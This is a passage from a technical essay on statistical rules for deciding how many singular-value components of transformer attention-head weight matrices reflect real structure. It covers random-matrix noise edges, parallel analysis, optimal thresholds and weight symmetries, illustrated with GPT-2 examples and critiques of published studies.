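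They tried all the versions of parallel analysis on genetic data from 1,043 people in 51 populations, with 9,730 genetic markers. Ordinary parallel analysis kept 212 components and the deterministic version kept 122. The version with deflation kept adding components until it reached 1,042, the maximum possible for the table, while the version with the higher threshold kept 4. Plots showed visible clusters in at least the first eight components. Nobody knows the correct number, but closely related versions of the best-regarded rule gave counts from 4 to 1,042 on real samples, the kind of data statisticians designed the rule for.

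To see how shadowing affects a head, suppose a 64 × 768 query matrix has singular values 20 and 2.5, followed by 62 values from random noise, none above 1.5. If the head's energy is spread evenly over the columns, shuffling gives a largest singular value of about 3.6, so component 2 fails even though it is clearly larger than the noise. After deflation, the threshold is about 1.5 and component 2 passes. Component 3 is then borderline because its singular value is also about 1.5, and accepting it would lower the threshold again.

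### Heavy tails and unequal factors

Jha tested what happens when the noise has heavy tails, with extreme values more common than in a normal distribution, and when strong and weak factors occur together. The proposed remedy, Rank PA, replaces every entry with its rank within its column and then runs the usual shuffling procedure on the ranks. The largest of 2,000 values becomes 2,000 however extreme it is, so a single huge entry can no longer dominate a column.

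Jha scored each method by how often it found exactly the right number of factors. One set of simulations had 2,000 cases, 200 variables and 12 weak factors of equal strength:

| Method | Normal noise | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rank PA | 100% | 100% |
| Parallel analysis | 100% | 10–15% |
| Deterministic parallel analysis | 80% | 0% |
| Deflated version | 80–81% | 0% |

When Jha made the factors much stronger, parallel analysis found the right number every time, even with heavy tails, so the tails matter mainly for factors close to the noise. Parallel analysis did worse when strong and weak factors were mixed. With 400 variables and loadings of 1 and 6, it never found the right number, even with normal noise. The deterministic version was right in 82 to 100 per cent of runs with normal noise and never with heavy tails.

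Rank PA was the most reliable method overall, but it scored zero in two of the eight mixed-strength settings, both with 24 factors, and rarely found the right number when there were 48 equal factors among 200 variables. Another drawback for attention heads is that the matrix of ranks has different singular vectors from the weight matrix. If Rank PA returned 5, the first five components of the head's matrix would not necessarily be the ones to keep.

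### A head has no sample

In factor analysis, analysts use a retention rule to generalize from the people they tested to those they didn't. With a sample of 297 people, they use it to judge how often the first eigenvalue would be as large as the one observed if the variables were unrelated in the population. Another 297 people would give slightly different eigenvalues, and the rule helps analysts avoid building a theory on a chance result. A paper in Psychometrika attributes the long influence of Horn's method to its simulation of random sampling.

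A trained head has no second sample from the same population, so the question of whether a component would reappear in one does not arise. Even the smallest of the head's 64 components is a real property of the matrix, and the model applies it to every token. The true number of factors, r, also has no obvious counterpart in the weights. It could mean the rank, which is usually 64, but an analyst who means something else has to define it.

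If we treat the training run as the random draw, since a different seed would have produced different weights, then each trained model is one observation and a single head is a sample of size one. The rows of its weight matrix can't serve as independent cases, because training adjusted them together to reduce the same error. It would also be unclear which head of a second model corresponds to head 9.6 of the first.

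An analyst could instead apply factor analysis to the head's activity rather than its weights. If each row of the table holds the 64 query values for one token, the tokens are the cases and the query values are the variables, and more text gives more cases. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the analyst would have to sample tokens that are far apart. This is a sensible use of factor analysis, but the number of factors retained describes the head on a particular body of text, so it can't justify a cut-off applied to the weights alone.

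### Which rules still mean something?

To apply Kaiser's rule to a query matrix, the analyst has to decide whether to treat the rows or the columns as the cases, and this choice can greatly change how many components the rule keeps. In a 64 × 768 matrix of pure noise, for example, no component reflects real structure. If the 64 rows are the cases, the 768 eigenvalues add up to 768, but at most 63 of them are above zero, so these average about 12. The smallest of the 63 is about 6, so they all exceed one and the rule keeps them all. If the 768 columns are the cases, there are 64 eigenvalues scattered around one, and the rule keeps roughly half.

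A fixed threshold of one has no meaning when applied directly to the squared singular values, without the correlation matrix, because their scale is arbitrary. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights multiplies the squared singular values of the query matrix by four but leaves the QK matrix and the model's behaviour unchanged.

MAP has a related problem when the head's 64 inner coordinates are the variables, because their correlations depend partly on how training happened to arrange them. The analyst can rotate these coordinates until the 64 rows of the query matrix are perpendicular, and rotate the key matrix in the same way so that the head still computes the same attention scores. If each row also averages to zero, the correlations between the rows are all zero. MAP then keeps no components, whatever it kept before the rotation, and Kaiser's rule keeps none either,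 because every eigenvalue equals one.

The scree test and the ratio test use only the shape of the spectrum, so rescaling and rotating don't affect them, but their justifications don't carry over to weights. The flat part of a head's spectrum isn't necessarily noise, and the argument for the ratio test assumes a data table that keeps growing, while the head dimension is fixed. On the QK matrix, the ratio test must also be limited to selecting fewer than 64 components. The 65th singular value is zero apart from rounding error, so without this limit the largest ratio would nearly always be between components 64 and 65, which only recovers the head dimension.

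Parallel analysis is the retention rule that applies best to weights, but its result describes how the weights are arranged rather than a population, so it needs no sample. Suppose the singular value of component 1 is larger than in 95 per cent of the shuffled matrices, which contain the same numbers in a different order. This shows only that the arrangement differs from the specific kind of disorder that the shuffle creates, so the meaning of the result depends on which entries the analyst shuffles.

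### What does scrambling a query matrix destroy?

In a query matrix, each of the 768 columns corresponds to one coordinate of the residual stream, and each of the 64 rows to one inner coordinate of the head. Permuting whole rows or columns is useless as a null model because it leaves every singular value unchanged. The null model has to shuffle individual entries instead, and there are three obvious ways to do this.

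| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it destroys | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each column | How strongly the head reads each stream coordinate | How the coordinates combine | A component that reads only a few stream coordinates |
| Within each row | The total strength of each inner coordinate | Which stream coordinates it reads | A component confined to a few inner coordinates |
| All 49,152 entries | Only the set of weights | All of the above | Less, but it can mistake unequal rows or columns for aligned ones |

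For example, suppose a head reads one stream coordinate ten times as strongly as any other. Shuffling all the entries breaks up that column, so the head's first component may stand out from the shuffled matrices. Shuffling within columns keeps the column's strength, so the first component may look ordinary. Both results are correct because they use different baselines. The first shuffle compares the head with a matrix that has no preferred coordinates, and the second compares it with one that has the same preferences but no coordination between them. An analyst who reports only "significant under permutation" omits which shuffle was used, and the result can depend on that choice.

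Shuffling within rows has a more serious defect, because rotating the head's inner coordinates can change its result even though the singular values and the head's behaviour stay the same. For example, a query matrix might have one singular value of 10 and 63 singular values of 1. In one choice of inner coordinates, each component is spread evenly over the 64 rows, and every row has length 1.6. Shuffling within rows then gives a largest singular value of about 2, so parallel analysis keeps the component with singular value 10. In another choice, that component occupies a row of its own, which has length 10. Shuffling the row's entries doesn't change its length, and a matrix's largest singular value is always at least the length of its longest row. Every shuffled matrix therefore has a largest singular value of at least 10, and parallel analysis keeps nothing.

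Shuffling within columns is much safer here, because rotating the inner coordinates does not change the length of any column. In this example it keeps component 1 under both choices. It still misses signals that are constant within each column. The usual remedy is to subtract the column means. In a table of test scores, this removes only the difficulty of each test, but in a query matrix it changes what the head computes.

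None of these shuffles carries over well to the QK matrix. A head's QK matrix is 768 by 768 but has rank at most 64, and shuffling its entries destroys this limit. Suppose all 64 of its singular values equal 1, so that no component stands out. Shuffling spreads the same energy over 768 components, and the largest singular value falls to about 0.58. Parallel analysis would therefore keep all 64 components, which only recovers the head dimension that was already known. For a query matrix whose 64 singular values all equal 1, the same procedure gives a threshold of about 1.3 and keeps no components.

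## Where does random noise end in a spectrum?

For a large matrix of independent random numbers, the squared singular values stop at a sharp edge, whose position depends only on the shape of the matrix and the variance of its entries. This edge accounts for the threshold found by shuffling query matrices. For a 64 × 768 matrix whose singular values all equal 1, shuffling gave a threshold of about 1.3, and random matrix theory predicts 1.289. When a matrix contains a real component as well as noise, the theory also predicts how strong the component must be to produce an outlier and how far the noise turns its direction.

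As in factor analysis, the model is X = S + N, where the signal S has a few components and the noise N has independent entries with mean zero and equal variance. Transposing a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so we can treat a query matrix as a 768 × 64 matrix with aspect ratio β = 64/768 = 1/12. We measure squared singular values in units of 768 times the variance of a noise entry, so each noise column has a squared length of about 1. If the 64 noise columns were exactly perpendicular, every squared singular value of N would also be about 1, but random columns overlap slightly by chance, which pushes some values up and others down.

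### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur calculated this spread in 1967. As the matrix grows and β stays fixed, the squared singular values of pure noise settle into a distribution with density:

```
f(t) = √((b − t)(t − a)) / (2πβt)      for t between a and b
a = (1 − √β)²        b = (1 + √β)²
```

For β = 1/12, √β is 0.289, so noise alone fills the range from 0.51 to the noise edge at 1.66. For a square matrix, the range is 0 to 4. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives a typical sample of 10 measurements on 10 unrelated variables, all with a variance of 1, whose eigenvalues ran from 0.003 to 3.07. Chance alone can make the largest eigenvalue a thousand times the smallest, with a steady decline in between.

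The edge stays in the same place for non-Gaussian noise if the entries' distribution has a finite fourth moment, a condition that limits how often extreme entries occur. With heavier tails, a single huge entry can create an outlier in the spectrum.

### How sharp is the edge?

In a finite matrix, the largest noise value fluctuates near the edge, following a distribution that Craig Tracy and Harold Widom first derived for symmetric random matrices. Johnstone asks whether a largest value of 4.25 in the 10 × 10 case, where the edge is 4, would be evidence of structure. Under the Tracy–Widom approximation, pure noise gives a larger value about 6 per cent of the time, so 4.25 is not evidence of structure by the usual 5 per cent standard.

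Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, supplies constants that make the approximation work well for small matrices. If the noise entries have variance 1, the largest squared singular value is approximately μ + σT, where T has the Tracy–Widom distribution. For a 768 × 64 matrix:

```
μ = (√767.5 + √63.5)²                                   = 1272.5
σ = (√767.5 + √63.5) × (1/√767.5 + 1/√63.5)^(1/3)       = 19.4

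divided by 768:   μ = 1.657    σ = 0.025
```

T is below −1.27 half the time, below 0.98 in 95 per cent of cases and below 2.02 in 99 per cent. The largest noise value therefore has a median of 1.62, a 95 per cent point of 1.68 and a 99 per cent point of 1.71. The edge would be a rather lax test, since the largest value exceeds it in about one pure-noise matrix in seven. Ma compared the approximation with 40,000 simulated matrices of each size. For 100 × 25 matrices, 95.0 per cent of the largest values fell below the predicted 95 per cent point.

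The same approach extends to later components. After accepting component 1, Ma estimates the noise variance from the remaining values and compares component 2 with the largest value of a noise matrix that has one column fewer. This conservative comparison is more likely to keep too few components than too many.

### A real component can leave no outlier

Now suppose the signal has one component, with squared singular value s in the same units. If s is at most √β, or 0.289 here, the largest value of X converges to the noise edge as the matrix grows, exactly as it would without the signal. The corresponding singular vectors become perpendicular to the true ones, so they contain no information about the signal's direction.

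Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, discovered this transition in complex Gaussian data and conjectured that real data would have the same critical point. Below the critical point, the largest eigenvalue has the same Tracy–Widom distribution as pure noise, whatever the strength of the signal. Above it, the largest eigenvalue separates from the bulk, and its fluctuations become Gaussian when a single component is strongest. Baik and colleagues derived the critical point by calculation and say they have no intuitive explanation for it. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved the transition for signal plus noise in rectangular matrices, for a broad class of noise.

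Johnstone describes a case from finance in which the transition misled people for years. In 1989 Stephen Brown simulated stock returns from four factors, with parameters calibrated to the New York Stock Exchange. With 80 time periods and 50 to 200 stocks, only the market factor stood out, and the other three were lost among the noise values. Matthew Harding later showed that these three were below the transition. No cut-off on that spectrum would have recovered them, so a matrix can have structure even when no values lie above the noise edge.

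The transition depends on how the noise spectrum thins out near its edge, and some kinds of noise have no transition. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give the example of a random rotation matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. Adding a component of any strength to it produces an outlier. A component with a singular value of 0.1 raises the largest singular value to about 1.05.

### Detected, but pointing the wrong way

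Above the transition, the component is visible, but the noise changes both its size and its direction. In squared units, the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi for the observed value t and for the squared cosine between each observed direction and the true one are:

```
                        general formula            s = 0.6, β = 1/12

observed value          t = (1 + s)(β + s)/s       1.6 × 0.683 / 0.6  = 1.82
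768-dimensional side    (s² − β)/(s² + s)          0.277 / 0.96       = 0.29
64-dimensional side     (s² − β)/(s² + βs)         0.277 / 0.41       = 0.67
```

A component of strength 0.6 appears at about 1.82, three times its true size. This is above both the noise edge and the 99 per cent point of 1.71, so a significance test would usually detect it. But the observed 768-dimensional direction is about 57 degrees from the true one (a squared cosine of 0.29), so 71 per cent of its squared length comes from noise. The 64-dimensional direction is off by about 35 degrees. The error is larger in 768 dimensions because noise can push the direction towards 767 others instead of 63.

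In a query matrix, the 768-dimensional side is the direction that the head reads from the residual stream, and the 64-dimensional side belongs to the head's inner coordinates, which nobody interprets directly. If a head's weights were a signal plus noise, the less reliable direction would be the 768-dimensional one, which analysts use to name the component.

To see the effect on a list of top tokens, suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens whose embeddings point in random directions, except for one token with a cosine of 0.2 with the true direction. The best of the unrelated tokens would reach only about 0.15 by chance, so a list made from the true direction would put the right token first. With the observed direction, the right token's expected cosine falls to 0.11, which would place it behind roughly 70 unrelated tokens. A token that lay exactly along the true direction would still come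 first, with a cosine of 0.54. Real embeddings are not random, but the example shows how a clearly significant component could produce a misleading list.

### When does keeping a component reduce the error?

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/√3*, look for the cut-off that best recovers the signal matrix S. They keep every component above a threshold, delete the rest, and measure the sum of squared differences between the result and S. Dropping a component of strength s costs s. Keeping it costs:

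```
t + s − 2(s² − β)/s

for s = 0.6:   1.82 + 0.60 − 0.92 = 1.50
```

The last term measures how much the observed component overlaps with the true one. At strength 0.6 the overlap is so small that the reconstruction error is 1.50 if the component is kept and 0.60 if it is dropped. An analyst who wants to reconstruct S will therefore get a smaller error by deleting the component, even though it is real and a good test would detect it.

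The two costs are equal when the observed value reaches the Gavish–Donoho threshold:

```
t* = 2(β + 1) + 8β / ((β + 1) + √(β² + 14β + 1))

β = 1/12:   t* = 2.167 + 0.667/2.558 = 2.43
β = 1:      t* = 16/3
```

The square root of 16/3 is 4/√3, or about 2.309. For an n × n matrix with noise of standard deviation σ, the threshold for ordinary singular values is therefore 2.309 × √n × σ, compared with an edge at 2 × √n × σ. The formulas give the following values for a 768 × 64 matrix:

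| True strength s | Observed value t | Squared cosine, 768 side | Squared cosine, 64 side | Error if kept | Error if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.66 | 0 | 0 | 1.86 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.69 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 1.71 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 1.28 | 2.43 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 10.09 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 9.00 |

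Gavish and Donoho prove that cutting just above the noise edge is inadmissible, meaning that some other rule is never worse and sometimes better. For large matrices, their threshold never gives a larger error, whatever the signal, and gives a smaller one whenever a component falls between the edge and the threshold. In a square matrix, keeping a component that has just cleared the edge adds about 5 units of error, while dropping it adds about 1. Their threshold even does at least as well as keeping the true number of components, because some real components are too distorted to help.

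The proof concerns reconstruction error, so it does not rule out using the edge, with a Tracy–Widom margin, as a test for signal. A component with a value below 2.43 is not necessarily noise. Between 1.71 and 2.43, there is good evidence of a real component, but the observed version approximates it poorly.

Passing the Gavish–Donoho threshold also doesn't guarantee that a component's direction is reliable. A component exactly at the threshold of 2.43 has a squared cosine of 0.53 on the 768-dimensional side, which puts it about 43 degrees from the true direction. The angle falls to about 18 degrees only when the observed value reaches around 10, or six times the noise edge. The threshold allows such a large error because it is based on the combined error in the component's size and both its directions, and the direction on the 64-dimensional side is much more accurate.

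If reconstruction is the goal, shrinkage works better than a hard cut. It reduces the singular values to compensate for the noise that inflates them. In Gavish and Donoho's comparison for square matrices, the worst-case error per component is 3 units with their threshold and 2 with the best shrinkage rule.

### Estimating the noise from the median

Calculating any of these numbers requires the variance of the noise, which analysts rarely know. Gavish and Donoho estimate it from the median singular value. If the signal has only a few components, most singular values come from noise, and a few very large ones hardly change the median. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the median expected for noise of a known variance, so comparing it with the observed median gives the estimate. For a square matrix, the threshold becomes about 2.858 times the median singular value.

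That multiplier applies only to square matrices. For a 768 × 64 matrix it is about 1.58. If the median singular value were 2.0, the threshold would be 3.16 and the estimated noise edge 2.61, both in ordinary singular values. Someone who used 2.858 by mistake would cut at 5.7. A QK matrix is square but the multiplier fails there as well. At least 704 of its 768 singular values are zero, so the median and the threshold are zero, and the rule keeps every component that isn't zero. (The noise edge of a product of two matrices also follows a different formula.)

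The median always produces a noise level, even if there is no noise. For example, suppose a 768 × 64 matrix is built exactly, with singular values 64, 63, 62 and so on down to 1. The median is 32.5, so the threshold is about 51.4, and the rule keeps 13 components and discards 51. The rule assumes a few signal components among many noise components, and the calculation does not show when that assumption is false. This is a serious concern for trained weights.

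### Noise with unequal variance or correlations

The edge at 1.66 assumes that the noise entries are independent and have equal variance. If half of the 64 columns instead have noise variance 0.4 and half have 1.6, the average is still 1, but the spectrum follows the generalised Marchenko–Pastur law that Dobriban and Owen use in deterministic parallel analysis, and its edge is at about 2.34. An analyst who assumed equal variances would mistake more than a dozen noise values above 1.66 for outliers.

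The median rule also fails here. The noise values form two separate groups, and the median falls in the gap between them, at a squared value of about 0.8. This gives a squared threshold of about 2.0, so the rule would keep several components of pure noise. Real signals are also harder to find, because a component now needs a strength of at least 0.54 to produce an outlier, compared with 0.29 before. If the component of strength 0.6 has a direction unrelated to the pattern of variances, it would appear at about 2.35, too close to the edge to distinguish from noise.

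Correlated noise causes the same problem. If neighbouring entries tend to rise and fall together, the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, even when every entry has the same variance. Checking that the columns have equal variance does not rule this out.

Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020), in *ScreeNOT*, extend the optimal threshold to noise of this kind without requiring the analyst to know its variances or correlations. They infer the shape of the noise spectrum from the observed singular values. The analyst supplies only the singular values, the dimensions of the matrix and a number k that is at least as large as the number of signal components. It can be a loose upper limit. ScreeNOT then works as follows:

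1. It removes the k largest singular values, since any of them might contain signal.
2. It replaces them with k artificial values that continue the noise spectrum up to a plausible edge. The spacing comes from the gap between values k + 1 and 2k + 1, on the assumption that the noise thins out near its edge as it does in the Marchenko–Pastur law.
3. It uses this repaired spectrum to calculate the point at which keeping a component starts to reduce the error.

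The calculation in the third step needs only averages over the repaired spectrum. Here y is an ordinary singular value, z runs over the values in the repaired spectrum, and a prime marks a derivative:

```
φ(y)  = average of y / (y² − z²)
φ̃(y)  = β φ(y) + (1 − β)/y
Ψ(y)  = y × (φ′(y)/φ(y) + φ̃′(y)/φ̃(y))

error if kept − error if dropped = y² × (1 + 4/Ψ(y))
```

Ψ is negative and rises as y increases. When it reaches −4, the two errors are equal, so ScreeNOT sets its threshold there. With equal variances and independent entries, this threshold is the Gavish–Donoho threshold. For the columns with variances 0.4 and 1.6, the same condition gives a squared threshold of about 3.17 instead of 2.43.

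Donoho and colleagues demonstrate ScreeNOT on a 500 × 500 matrix with four planted components, with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and noise that is correlated within each column. They set k to 12. An exhaustive search showed that keeping three components gave the lowest error, and ScreeNOT's threshold fell between the third and fourth values. They prove that, in large enough matrices, ScreeNOT almost always achieves the lowest error possible with any threshold on that particular matrix, even one chosen with knowledge of the signal.

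The proof assumes that the signal has a small, fixed number of components, that its directions are random relative to the noise, and that the noise produces no outliers of its own. Donoho and colleagues also expect poor results when k is large compared with the smaller dimension of the matrix. This limits the method for a matrix with 64 singular values. With k = 10, ScreeNOT would estimate the noise edge from values 11 to 21, so if some of those contained signal, it would treat that signal as noise.

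If the analyst knows the noise correlations, a better option than moving the threshold is to transform the matrix so that the noise is equal in every direction, compute the singular vectors, and then reverse the transformation. Under Gaussian noise and random signal directions, the resulting directions are at least as close to the true ones as the original singular vectors are. ScreeNOT changes only which components are kept, not their directions. Donoho and colleagues point out that parallel analysis may be preferable for counting statistically significant factors, since ScreeNOT, like the Gavish–Donoho threshold, minimises reconstruction error.

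## Which matrix and which noise model fit an attention head?

A noise edge is informative about a head only if it applies to a matrix whose singular values depend on what the head does. This rules out the separate query, key, value and output matrices, whose singular values can change without affecting the head's behaviour. The QK and OV matrices are suitable, with some care over normalisation and position. But each is a product of two matrices, so the Marchenko–Pastur law does not describe their noise. For a head of GPT-2 small, the upper edge for a product of two random matrices is about 2.04 times the mean squared singular value, compared with 1.66 times for a single one.

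### One head, many possible weights

Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix Λ. If we multiply the query weights by Λ and the key weights by its inverse transpose, the two changes cancel in the QK matrix. A similar pair of changes cancels in the OV matrix:

```
(Λ W_Q)ᵀ (Λ⁻ᵀ W_K)  =  W_Qᵀ Λᵀ Λ⁻ᵀ W_K  =  W_Qᵀ W_K
(W_O Λ⁻¹) (Λ W_V)   =  W_O W_V
```

The query and key biases can absorb the same change, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) sets out, so every attention score stays as it was. The separate spectra do not. Here is a case with a stream of width 3 and a head dimension of 2:

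```
W_Q = W_K = ⎡ 1  0  0 ⎤        Λ = ⎡ 10  0 ⎤
            ⎣ 0  1  0 ⎦            ⎣  0  1 ⎦

singular values      before        after
W_Q                  1, 1          10, 1
W_K                  1, 1          1, 0.1
QK matrix            1, 1, 0       1, 1, 0
```

After the change, the query matrix seems to have one dominant component, although the head treats both directions equally. Conversely, if the query matrix has full rank, some Λ makes all its singular values equal to 1, and the key matrix then has the same non-zero singular values as the QK matrix.

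Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that for standard attention, under conditions that typical weights meet, the only weight changes that preserve the output are choosing a Λ for each product and reordering the heads. As a result, a model with 110 million parameters has over 1.1 million redundant dimensions. They also applied such changes to trained GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the outputs before and after agreed to machine precision.

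Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that any quantity that changes under Λ is a property of one particular set of weights, not of the function the model computes. They accept that the geometry of those weights is still a fact about the trained model, since training produces only one set, but argue that anyone who wants to claim more should first show that the geometry recurs across seeds and training runs. Some properties of the separate matrices do not change under Λ. One is the subspace of the residual stream that a query matrix reads, so Λ does not affect the comparisons of such subspaces by Yamagiwa and colleagues.

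### Position, gains and biases

Rotary position encoding, which LLaMA and Qwen models use, removes most of this freedom for queries and keys. It groups the 64 inner coordinates into 32 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score for two tokens at distance τ becomes x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K x_j, where R(τ) contains the rotations. Λ must now leave the score unchanged at every distance. Yao and colleagues show that this permits only one rotation and one scale factor per pair, or 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom, but *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that query heads sharing one set of values must also share the change.

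Even 64 numbers make the separate spectra unreliable, since an analyst can multiply one pair of query rows by 10 and divide the matching key rows by 10 without changing the attention scores. A rotary head's QK matrices can also have quite different spectra at different distances. Suppose a head has a single pair of inner coordinates, and its query and key matrices both have singular values of 3 and 1 along them. With no rotation, the QK matrix has singular values 9 and 1, so one component dominates. At a distance where the pair turns by 90 degrees, the large query direction lines up with the small key direction, so the singular values are 3 and 3 and neither component dominates. Multiplying W_Qᵀ by W_K without the rotation gives the matrix for distance zero, where a token attends to itself.

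Normalisation affects the product too. Before a head reads a token, layer normalisation subtracts the average of its coordinates, rescales it, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a bias. The matrix that acts on the normalised token therefore includes the gains on both sides:

```
folded QK matrix = diag(g) W_QK diag(g)
```

If the stored QK matrix has singular values 1 and 1 along two coordinates with gains of 3 and 1, the folded matrix has singular values 9 and 1. The model's function determines only the folded matrix, because halving a gain and doubling every weight that reads that coordinate changes the stored matrix but not what the model computes. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) mentions scaling symmetries of this sort in addition to those of attention itself.

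*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) notes that normalised tokens are perpendicular to the vector of all ones. Any part of the folded matrix that acts on this direction has no effect, however large it is, so the analyst should project it out. The key bias has no effect on the attention weights either, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row. In the 769 × 769 matrix that Franco and Crovella use to include the biases, the last column contains only terms of this kind. These terms still change the matrix's singular values, so it is safer to set the column to zero.

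### Deriving the edge for a product

Burda, Nowak and colleagues (2011), in *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices*, derived an equation for the spectrum of a product of any number of independent Gaussian matrices. For a head there are two factors, and c = d_h/d is the ratio of their dimensions. If we keep only the d_h non-zero values and scale them so that the mean squared singular value is 1, the equation becomes:

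```
x(z) = (1 + z)(1 + cz)² / z
```

Here x is a position on the axis of squared singular values, and z is the average of λ/(x − λ) over the head's squared singular values λ. Far above the spectrum, z is close to zero. As x moves down towards the largest λ, z grows more and more steeply, until its slope becomes infinite at the edge. This means that x momentarily stops changing as z changes, so the edges are the values of x(z) where its derivative is zero:

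```
2cz² + cz − 1 = 0

c = 1/12:    z =  2.21   gives   x = 2.04    (upper edge)
             z = −2.71   gives   x = 0.38    (lower edge)
```

The equation for a single matrix has one factor of (1 + cz) instead of two, and the same calculation gives the familiar upper edge of (1 + √c)², or 1.66. The product has a wider spectrum because each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these distortions compound.

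We can check the formula with square matrices, where c = 1. The derivative is zero at z = 1/2, where x = 1.5 × 2.25 / 0.5 = 27/4, or 6.75. This is the known edge for a product of two square matrices, whose spectrum belongs to the Fuss–Catalan family. The edge for one square matrix is 4.

For GPT-2's dimensions, the two edges differ by 23 per cent, or 11 per cent in ordinary singular values. Integrating the density between them, from 1.66 to 2.04, gives about 8 per cent of the total, so a head made of pure noise would have about five of its 64 components above the single-matrix edge. An analyst using that edge would mistake those components for a low-rank role.

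The OV matrix has the same dimensions, so it has the same edges. Rotary encoding does not move the edges, because a rotated Gaussian matrix is still Gaussian with the same variance. Unequal gains do move them, so the analyst has to multiply the columns of the random factors by the same gains before computing the edges.

The product structure of a QK matrix is easy to miss in its individual entries. Angerami simulates random products at d = 1,000 in the blog post *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* and finds that their entries are almost indistinguishable from Gaussian numbers. Angerami therefore recommends a Gaussian of the same width as the reference for the entries of trained QK matrices. This reference is reasonable for a histogram of entries, but a matrix of independent Gaussian entries cannot be the null for a spectrum because it lacks the product's rank limit.

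The distinction doesn't always matter in theoretical work. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) show that replacing the query and key matrices with one fused Gaussian matrix gives the same distribution of attention patterns when the stream is much wider than the text is long, even though the distribution of the weights is different. In other settings, the product structure affects the attention weights. Nait Saada and colleagues had assumed independent entries in their analysis of untrained heads, and so a Marchenko–Pastur bulk. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026) correct this in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, proving that the bulk extends further, which makes the gap below the largest singular value narrower than the independent model predicts.

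### Two GPT-2 heads

Angerami tested the edge by simulation in *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a later post still marked as work in progress. The simulated heads had GPT-2's dimensions and Gaussian query and key weights. Their spectra had roughly the Marchenko–Pastur shape, but the upper tail went beyond the single-matrix edge. A separate calculation from the moments of the product agreed well with the simulations.

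Angerami then compared two trained heads with this baseline. Head 7.6 follows it closely, with only slight deviations among the largest values. In head 1.0, the largest values are well above the bulk, which begins at a kink near the fourth value. Across the model, the largest values are in the earliest layers, but heads within a layer vary widely. In layer 0, some heads have a compact bulk and others have one or two dominant values.

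Angerami interprets a head like 7.6 as one in which training has not singled out any direction. The spectrum alone can't support this, because it contains no information about the directions. Neither 7.6 nor 1.0 is among the 26 heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified in that task, so their results don't help settle this.

A head's spectrum can also differ from noise by being too flat. According to Angerami, the largest squared singular value in most GPT-2 heads is roughly 4 times the smallest non-zero one. Under the product null, the ratio would be about 5.4 (2.04 divided by 0.38). If the rough figure is right, the typical head has a narrower spectrum than pure noise, and a test that only checks for values above the upper edge would miss this. Angerami also seems to have multiplied the query and key weights without including the gains, which could change the result for individual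 heads.

### Single-matrix edges in published work

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics of Multi-head Latent Attention*, used the single-matrix edge to compare ways of compressing keys and queries. They trained three versions of a 130-million-parameter LLaMA model and tracked how many squared singular values exceeded the edge (the outliers), how far the largest exceeded it and how much energy the outliers held. Standard attention had 60 to 65 outliers per layer, which held nearly 70 per cent of the energy. A "decoupled" version, in which all heads share one rotary component, had none. They concluded that sharing this component prevents a few directions from dominating.

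Jha and Reagen stacked all the heads of a layer together and analysed G = W_Q W_Kᵀ, which is not the QK matrix of any head. The product sums over the residual stream, so its rows and columns correspond to the heads' inner coordinates. Most of this 768 × 768 matrix compares the query weights of one head with the key weights of another, which the model never combines. The change described earlier turns G into Λ G Λ⁻¹. This preserves the eigenvalues but can change the singular values, which Jha and Reagen measured.

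Their noise edge for standard attention is 4, but the edge for a product of two square noise matrices is 6.75. They report that the largest value exceeds 4 by about 2 on average, so it is near 6, which is within the range of product noise. In layer 6 it exceeds 4 by about 4, so it is an outlier by the product edge too. In the units their formula assumes, pure noise would put about 47 values per layer above 4, so a count of 60 to 65 is not striking. The energy is harder to explain as noise, because those 47 values would hold only about 31 per cent of it.

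The formula assumes weights with a variance of 1, but the paper describes no step that matches it to the scale of the trained weights. For the decoupled version, the edge is 19.9, yet noise with a variance of 1 would have all 32 of its non-zero values between about 54 and 293. Jha and Reagen found no values above the edge, so the trained weights probably have a variance far below 1. The absence of outliers may therefore reflect small weights instead of evenly used directions.

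Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, applied a single-matrix edge to the separate query, key, value and output matrices of 11 models, again with all heads together. One random matrix is the right null for one weight matrix, but a head's function does not determine the spectra of these separate matrices. Their noise estimate is also too low for square matrices. They divide the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the longer side to the shorter, which for a square matrix gives about a third of the true noise variance. The usual formula then puts the edge at twice the median. About 31 per cent of the squared singular values of a pure-noise matrix lie above that point, or 241 values in a 768 × 768 matrix. For BERT-base, whose matrices are this size, they report averages of 275 outliers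 per layer in the query matrices and 261 in the output matrices. Most of these could be an artefact of the threshold.

### What should count as noise?

The product edge applies to Gaussian factors, but an analyst could reasonably compare a trained head with a different baseline. The choice of baseline determines what it means to call an outlier "learned."

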